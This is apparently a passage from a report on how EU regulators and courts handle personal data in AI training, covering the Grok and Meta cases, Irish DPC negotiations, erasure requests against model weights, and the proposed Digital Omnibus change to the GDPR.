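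The Garante has since fined another chatbot company, Character Technologies, €158,000, according to *AI*, a July 2026 news report from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The company's service lets users talk to invented characters. The Garante found that the company had informed users poorly, had weak protections for children, and was late in assessing risks and appointing an EU representative. Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, which probably explains why Italy could still act alone.

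### The deleted posts behind Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission used a court application to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on public posts by European users. Irish law lets the commission ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when people's rights need urgent protection. It applied on 8 August 2024, the first time it had used this power as a lead authority (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

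X denied breaking the GDPR and called the orders "draconian". Judge Leonie Reynolds accepted that the case was urgent. She said X seemed to agree that extra safeguards were necessary, but had introduced them months after it began using the posts and had not given them to all users at once. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the data.

On 4 September 2024, X made its earlier promise permanent. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reports that X undertook to delete posts collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024 and not to process them. X's lawyer said the company had already deleted them, and the judge closed the case without making an order.

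This is the clearest European example of a company deleting training data under pressure from an authority. But the reported terms cover the posts and do not mention the weights of any model trained on them. Reynolds had said in August that X appeared to be using the data to train the first version of Grok. If so, the deletion stopped X from using the posts again but left whatever the model had already learned. It also removed the text that an auditor would need to test what Grok had memorised. By contrast, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

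Because X settled, the court never decided whether legitimate interest allowed the company to use the posts. On the day the case ended, the Commission asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. In spring 2025, the Commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European data for training.

### Meta's public posts and the Cologne ruling

Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the Irish data protection authority's request. After revising the plan, it announced in April 2025 that training would start on 27 May.

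A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May, according to the timeline in CR-online (2025). The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta was due to begin training. It found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms. The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal ground, noting that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, told users they had a right to object, and given them time to do so before training began.

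According to heise's *Cologne ruling*, the court also took the view that people who reveal sensitive information about themselves in a public account or post have made it public, because the average user must know that anyone can see it and that search engines can find it. The Article 9 ban then does not apply. For sensitive information about someone else, the court thought the ban takes effect only once that person asks for the information to be removed from the post or the training data, though it was not entirely sure of this.

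Suppose a friend of Ines wrote in a public Facebook post that Ines had been in hospital after a seizure, which Ines had not made public herself. On the court's reasoning, Meta could use the post until Ines asked for its removal, which she could do only if she knew it existed. If she found it only after training, Meta could remove it from its dataset, but the model might already have learned from it.

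The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the ruling convincing. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that it is preliminary and does not bind other courts, and predicts criticism of its treatment of sensitive data and children's data. FAU's *Blogged* (2025) summarises an analysis by the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch, who has serious concerns about the German proceedings. The court ruled 11 days after the application, which left very little time to examine how Meta removes identifying details or whether its filters work. The ruling shows that one court would not stop the training at short notice, but it is weaker evidence that the training complies with the GDPR.

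### Changes that companies negotiated in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission deals with most AI products without going to court. It reviews a company's plans, often before launch, and recommends changes. Its September report on this work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes the process as voluntary and similar to a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops a product under a regulator's supervision.

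Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviewed about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, reports that AI accounted for 25 per cent of the commission's contacts with companies by May 2026, and that 79 per cent of those contacts concerned generative AI. According to the commission's own summary, the *DPC AI Insights Report*, most reviews ended in recommendations and brought significant improvements in data minimisation, transparency, legal grounds and the protection of children.

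The table shows some of the changes, from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Company and product | Main changes | Start in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, training on public posts | Simpler objection form that works in the app and throughout Europe; longer notice; removal of identifying details; filters on training data and outputs | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users | Clearer privacy information; advice to users to monitor the agent | July 2025 |
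| Etsy, customer support chatbot | Link to more information when a chat opens; published retention periods for transcripts | September 2025 |
| LinkedIn, training on members' data | Fewer types of data, from a shorter period; filters for sensitive pages and groups, including trade union content; stronger exclusion of under-18s; clearer notices about opting out | Planned for November 2025 |

LinkedIn's changes do most for data minimisation, but the authority does not say how much data LinkedIn cut, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reduction was large. Meta's changes mainly improve the right to object. Users also learned that they could keep all their published posts out of training by making them private, although this also hid the posts from the public.

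Objection forms help people who have an account and see the notice in time. They do much less for people who appear in someone else's post. They also require each person to act, whereas data minimisation protects people who never hear about the training.

Transparency was the most common problem, arising in 72 per cent of the DPC supervision team's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system worked. The DPC replied that telling people afterwards does not replace the duty to inform them before processing begins. It also told companies not to rely on notices that are hard to find or attached to features people do not use.

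The authority says it has neither approved Meta's and LinkedIn's training nor found it compliant. It required both companies to report on how well their safeguards work. LinkedIn had to report within five months of starting, and Meta after completing a training run with European data. If those reports became public, outsiders could check whether the filters and objection forms had worked. For now, the annual report is good evidence of what the authority asked for and what the companies conceded, but it doesn't establish whether the training was lawful.

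The cases may also be unrepresentative, because the annual report describes only five AI products by name, and companies that expect serious objections may never submit their plans for voluntary review. Companies may have offered changes they were already planning. Meta's 11-month pause is stronger evidence of the authority's influence, because the company gave up nearly a year of training on European posts.

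### Private messages and AI agents

On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages. It had been talking to them for some weeks about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and other personalised tools. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) does not name the companies.

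Users can connect an agent to their email or direct messages to, for example, find a booking or draft a reply. Several of the companies had planned to train models on data these tools extracted from the messages. The authority told them that training on private communications seriously intrudes on the private space of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. The companies then gave what the authority calls "clear commitments" not to do it. The authority says it will work to ensure the companies keep these commitments and will take further action if necessary.

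The authority was especially concerned about people who write to someone with an agent. Suppose Ines has a seizure and emails a patient to cancel an appointment, and the patient has connected an agent to the mailbox. Ines probably doesn't know about the agent and cannot switch off training in the patient's account, so an opt-out offered to the patient would not protect her. A ban on this kind of training protects both of them without requiring Ines to act.

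Talks about special category data are continuing. An agent connected to a health app, for example, could read a user's diagnoses. The authority says companies may train on such data only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use special category data for training, but the authority has not announced a commitment from all of them. It reminded people that they can opt out of AI training and encouraged them to read each company's policy.

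The announcement concerns only training. An agent may still read Ines's email to do its job, and its operator may still keep a log of what the agent read. The authority says it will continue to work with its European counterparts to examine other data protection issues that agents raise.

The authority takes a much firmer position on private messages than on public posts, where it let Meta and LinkedIn proceed with safeguards. But it has published no formal decision that a company could challenge in court, and outsiders cannot check whether a company they use made the commitment. Someone who suspects a breach would have to rely on the authority's monitoring or make a complaint.

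### Orders to delete models

EU authorities can order a company to erase a model, but none appears to have ordered this for a large language model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete smaller models built on data they had obtained or used wrongly.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built with users' data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite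 Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years and to delete images of customers and the models built from them. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged people as likely shoplifters.

None of these was a general-purpose language model. The FTC's orders do not give the models' sizes, but face recognition networks of that period typically had tens of millions of weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a 70-billion-weight language model. Such a network would cost far less to replace than a language model of that size, and fewer products would depend on it.

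The legal reasoning also differs. The FTC required deletion because of how the company had obtained or used the data, so that the company could not keep the benefit. It did not have to prove that any customer's face was recoverable from the weights. Ines's right to erasure, by contrast, covers a model only if it contains personal data about her.

Applying the American remedy to a large language model would remove Ines's data along with everything else the model had learned. The remedy would make most sense if a developer had built the model largely on unlawfully obtained data, and one forum post among billions of pages would hardly justify it.

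No European authority appears to have ordered a company to remove one person's data from the weights of a large model. noyb's Norwegian complaint against OpenAI, which asks for the model to be fine-tuned, is still pending. To make such an order, an authority would have to find that the weights contain the person's data, then decide what kind of removal to require and how to check it. The cases so far would support an order to delete Ines's post from the training collection and keep it out of future training, but an order to remove it from the weights would probably be the first of its kind.

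## How regulators say erasure requests should be handled, and the proposed change to the GDPR

The company that receives Ines's request has no earlier order to follow, so it has to work from guidance. In January 2026 the French authority explained how it would weigh such a request, but its guidance does not bind the Belgian or Irish authorities, or any court.

### Weighing harm against cost

CNIL treats erasure from a training collection much like erasure from any other large dataset. It calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" when the data is in the model itself, and accepts that a company may sometimes refuse a request because of cost.

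The company first has to consider how sensitive the data are and what could happen to Ines if the model disclosed them. It also has to consider harm from false statements, such as a chatbot reporting that a living person is dead. It can weigh these factors against the difficulty and expense of complying, including the computation, staff time and environmental effects of retraining. CNIL allows this on the basis of the freedom to conduct a business.

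It gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly describes the roles of public figures. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, someone discovers that a model trained on real insurance cases reveals the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

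Ines's case falls between these two. Like the insurance customer, she is a private person with a confidential matter, but her data are in a large language model, which is probably far more expensive to retrain than an insurance tool. The two examples differ in the person's public role, the sensitivity of the information and probably the cost of retraining, so it is unclear from them which difference decides the outcome. The fact that Ines's data concern her health should weigh heavily. Most likely, the company could refuse to retrain the model immediately but would have to keep her diagnosis out of the model's answers in some other way.

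CNIL warns developers that they may later have to grant a request they can refuse now, if techniques for identifying or removing a person's data improve. The cost argument is also weak where a system stores training data explicitly. For example, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, keeps some of its training examples in the finished model, where staff can find them.

### Periodic retraining and the limits on filters

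A developer may collect requests and retrain periodically, but the GDPR gives it at most three months to act on each one. Suppose the company starts retraining every T months and needs L months to train and test each new model. A request that arrives at a random moment then waits between L and L + T months. If L is under three months and L + T is over three, the share of requests that the company meets in time is

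(3 − L) / T

If training takes two months and a new run starts every six months, that is one request in six. To meet every deadline, the company would have to start a new run every month. Each run would also have to start from weights that Ines's post had never influenced.

CNIL therefore lets developers use output filters until the next retraining. Once the new model is ready, the developer has to supply it to customers and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. The developer should also encourage people who have older versions to delete or replace them.

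If retraining remains disproportionate, the developer can use a filter as a long-term solution, but must demonstrate that it works well and that users cannot bypass it. Few filters would pass a strict version of this test, because a user can describe Ines without naming her.

CNIL prefers general rules that detect personal data in any answer and replace them with codes. Such rules suit an insurance tool that doesn't need to name anyone, but not a general chatbot, which must be able to name ministers and novelists, because a name alone doesn't show whether someone is a public figure. A chatbot company would probably have to filter answers using a list of people who had made requests, which CNIL considers second best. The company must then secure the list and check whether the filter makes it easier to work out who is on it. If other businesses run the model, the company must also enable them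 to apply the filter.

### Whether Article 17 requires retraining

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen took a stricter view in 2023. They argued that full retraining was then the only unlearning method "with a theoretically proven guarantee", so a request for retraining "has a legal basis in Art. 17 of the GDPR" (quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues).

The wording of Article 17 gives this view considerable support. Neither the six grounds for erasure nor the five exceptions mention the cost of deletion. But under the same article, a controller that must erase data it has made public has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, "taking account of available technology and the cost of implementation". Article 19 similarly excuses a controller from notifying recipients if this would involve disproportionate effort. A court could infer that legislators deliberately left cost out of the main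 duty to erase.

CNIL reasons that erasure essentially follows from the right to object, which involves a balancing test. But only one of the six grounds for erasure depends on that right. Another ground is unlawful processing, which involves no balancing test and would apply if the company never had an Article 9 exception for Ines's health data. CNIL's approach therefore fits a model trained on lawfully used data better than one trained on data the developer had no right to use.

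Juliussen and colleagues' argument also has a weak step. Article 17 requires the company to erase personal data but does not prescribe a method. SISA, which splits training data into separate parts, also achieves exact unlearning, but only if the developer built the model that way from the start. A less complete removal might be enough too. If nobody could extract Ines's diagnosis by any means reasonably likely to be used, the company could argue, on the EDPB's reasoning, that the weights no longer contained personal data about her, but it would need far better evidence than a chatbot's refusal to answer.

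Cost is also harder to assess than either side suggests, because one retraining run can serve many requests. A €50 million run that meets 100,000 requests costs €500 per request. If the company is going to train a new model from scratch anyway for commercial reasons, leaving out Ines's post adds almost nothing to the cost. Disproportionate cost is therefore a good reason not to retrain immediately, but it doesn't do much to justify using her post again in the next model.

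Unlearning methods that need less computing power also raise legal problems. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how far damage to the model can justify refusing an erasure request. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, so their providers may be especially reluctant to use a method that reduces it. If the damage falls mainly on one group, such as people with epilepsy, the company may also breach the GDPR's fairness principle. Graßhoff and colleagues see little role for filters except as an emergency measure when every other measure would be disproportionate.

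The table shows how Ines's request to erase her forum post would fare under four positions. The Hamburg Commissioner speaks for one German state, and other German authorities may disagree.

| Position | Does her right cover the weights? | Must the company retrain? | What can she expect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | Only if it is proportionate | Removal from the training data and a filter, at least until the next retraining |
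| Hamburg Commissioner | No | No | Removal from the training data and action on the chatbot's output |
| EDPB | Yes, if the model is not anonymous | An authority should consider retraining before ordering deletion of the model | A decision based on the facts of her case |
| Juliussen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A new model trained without her data |

### Copies and derived models

A corrected model protects Ines only where it replaces the old one. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, the company has to replace the model only once.

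If the company has given copies to particular customers, Article 19 requires it to notify them of the erasure. Ines can also ask who those customers are. But the article requires only notification, and the company cannot recall a copy unless the contract allows it, which is why CNIL's advice on contracts matters.

If the company has published the weights, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the erasure request. Graßhoff and colleagues note that the GDPR has no equivalent duty for corrections, so Ines would be in a weaker position if she wanted a false statement corrected rather than erased. They also consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone who has downloaded a public model. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. If one in a thousand of those copies were still in use and each took up 140 gigabytes, replacing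 them all would require transferring 140 petabytes.

Customers and members of the public also build new models from their copies, and these new models can become the untraceable "models in the dark" that Graßhoff and colleagues describe. Suppose five customers each build a model from the company's, five other businesses adapt each of those models, and five more adapt each of the adapted versions. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 derived models. If the company knows only its direct customers, it can notify the makers of just five of these models, or 3 per cent.

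Recipients could pass the notice on, because any controller that erases the data has the same duty to notify its own recipients. The notice would stop at the first business that ignored it or decided its copy contained no personal data. A business without the training data could reach that conclusion in good faith under the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB*.

Releasing a corrected base model does not correct the models built from the old one. A customer that has fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new one. A developer could build in automatic updates, as with ordinary software, but someone running public weights on their own computer could switch them off. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that a company further down the supply chain might sometimes be better able to carry out the erasure, for instance if the original developer lacks the resources.

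Ines may not know whom to ask first. If the chatbot she uses runs on a derived model, its operator could correct that model without changing the original. If she writes to the original developer instead, the derived models may still contain her data.

Prevention is easier for training datasets. CNIL recommends that developers share them through an interface where possible, particularly if the risk is high, or at least log who downloads them. A developer can also use the licence to require anyone who reuses the dataset to act on later erasures, but it has to add this term before sharing the data.

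### How the AI clause disappeared and returned

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change the law behind this guidance. The proposal included a new Article 88c that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It also narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person.

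The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026. White quotes the Supervisor's warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise between member states had already dropped the definition.

Member states took longer to decide about AI. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Latvia warned that an exception for a single technology could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a controller uses. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a second compromise, dated 15 April, explicitly rejected Article 88c. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*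 (2026) still predicted that the Council would deliver less reform than the Commission wanted.

Ireland, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026, reintroduced the clause as Article 88bis. noyb attacked a leaked version in September, as did the European teachers' unions in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

Some governments objected too, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Estonia and Latvia argued that the clause was not technologically neutral. Several countries got a right to object added. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on their position, which includes Article 88bis.

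### What the Council's text would change

The table compares the current GDPR with the Council's position, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes it.

| Subject | GDPR now | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI | Companies can argue that they have a legitimate interest | The law would name legitimate interest as a possible ground for developing and operating AI |
| Right to object | Applies if the company relies on legitimate interest or a public task | Would apply to all AI processing, whatever the legal ground |
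| Special category data left in training data | The company needs an exception under Article 9 | A new exception would cover incidental leftovers, on conditions |
| Access requests | A company can refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests | Refusing unfounded or excessive requests would become easier |
| Pseudonymised data | Court rulings decide when they are personal data | Would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people |
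| Reporting data breaches to the authority | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |

The exception for special category data matters most to Ines. A company could not collect such data deliberately, and its training data could contain them only as an incidental remainder. The company would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and prevent disclosure to third parties.

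This exception, like the EDPB's conditions for sensitive data collected by accident, would fit a passing reference in a newspaper article better than a post from a patient forum. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, lists the scope of the exception in the original proposal as one of the points that needed clarifying.

If a court applied the exception to weights, the outcome would depend largely on when deletion counts as impossible. Retraining is possible but expensive, so if legislators mean literal impossibility, the company would have to retrain, as Juliussen and colleagues argue. If very high cost also counts, a filter would be enough, and the law would come close to CNIL's position. The ban on disclosure to third parties could be stricter than current practice. A developer that published weights from which someone could extract Ines's diagnosis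 would struggle to claim that it had prevented disclosure.

The wider right to object would change little for her, because AI companies mostly rely on legitimate interest, and people can already object to the use of their data on that ground. It would help people whose data a company used on another ground, such as a contract.

KIberblick notes that the Council's press release leaves open how far the change to access requests would go. A company might try to call a request for "everything you hold about me" excessive, so Ines would be safer asking about one forum post at a known web address. Access requests also serve purposes beyond privacy. The netzpolitik.org topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* points out that Uber drivers used them to defend their rights at work. It also mentions a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Commission's original proposal would weaken employees'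 data rights.

The rule on pseudonymised data resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. If the recipient passed the data to someone who could identify the people in it, the GDPR would apply again. Companies that process data on another organisation's behalf would always be covered.

### The dispute over Article 88bis

noyb calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its reading, processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume that a company's interest outweighs the individual's. This would cover old chats and social media posts, and people who had never been customers of an AI company. noyb also argues that the change would mainly benefit large American companies, which already have the most data, and that the promised safeguards only repeat duties that apply anyway.

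The Irish government defends the package as a simplification. Its minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said in a Council statement reported by White that it would cut compliance costs and support competitiveness and innovation. Foreign minister Helen McEntee said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", as reported in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Both statements concern the whole package and do not address noyb's objection to the AI clause.

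The main disagreement is over whether a company would still have to weigh its interest against the individual's. KIberblick says it would, because Article 88bis refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which requires this balancing test. That seems a better reading than one that makes the processing automatically lawful. But the company would do the weighing first, and a law that names AI as a legitimate interest would make its conclusion harder to challenge.

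Sources disagree about whether Germany supported the text. noyb says that the Council approved it with German support. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. KIberblick repeats this but cites the outlet that published Rudl's report, so it is not independent confirmation. Austria had rejected an earlier compromise on 8 October and demanded more ambition, according to the press release *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (APA-OTS, 2026), which is consistent with an Austrian vote against the text.

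Rudl's account is more specific and probably correct about the vote. Germany may have voted against this text while still supporting the package's general direction, including easier AI training. Ströbele Romero describes Germany as the strongest advocate of further changes and reports that it stopped an earlier vote while proposing to exempt certain businesses, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) also names Germany and Ireland as supporters of the technology companies' lobbying campaign. According to KIberblick, Germany's main complaints about the text included weak protection for trade secrets.

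Article 88bis is part of the Council's negotiating position and is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions and the Commission can begin negotiating a final text only after that. Ströbele Romero reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree sharply. The Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". In October they were still working through more than 1,500 amendments. Until a final text takes effect, the company has to answer Ines under the current GDPR.
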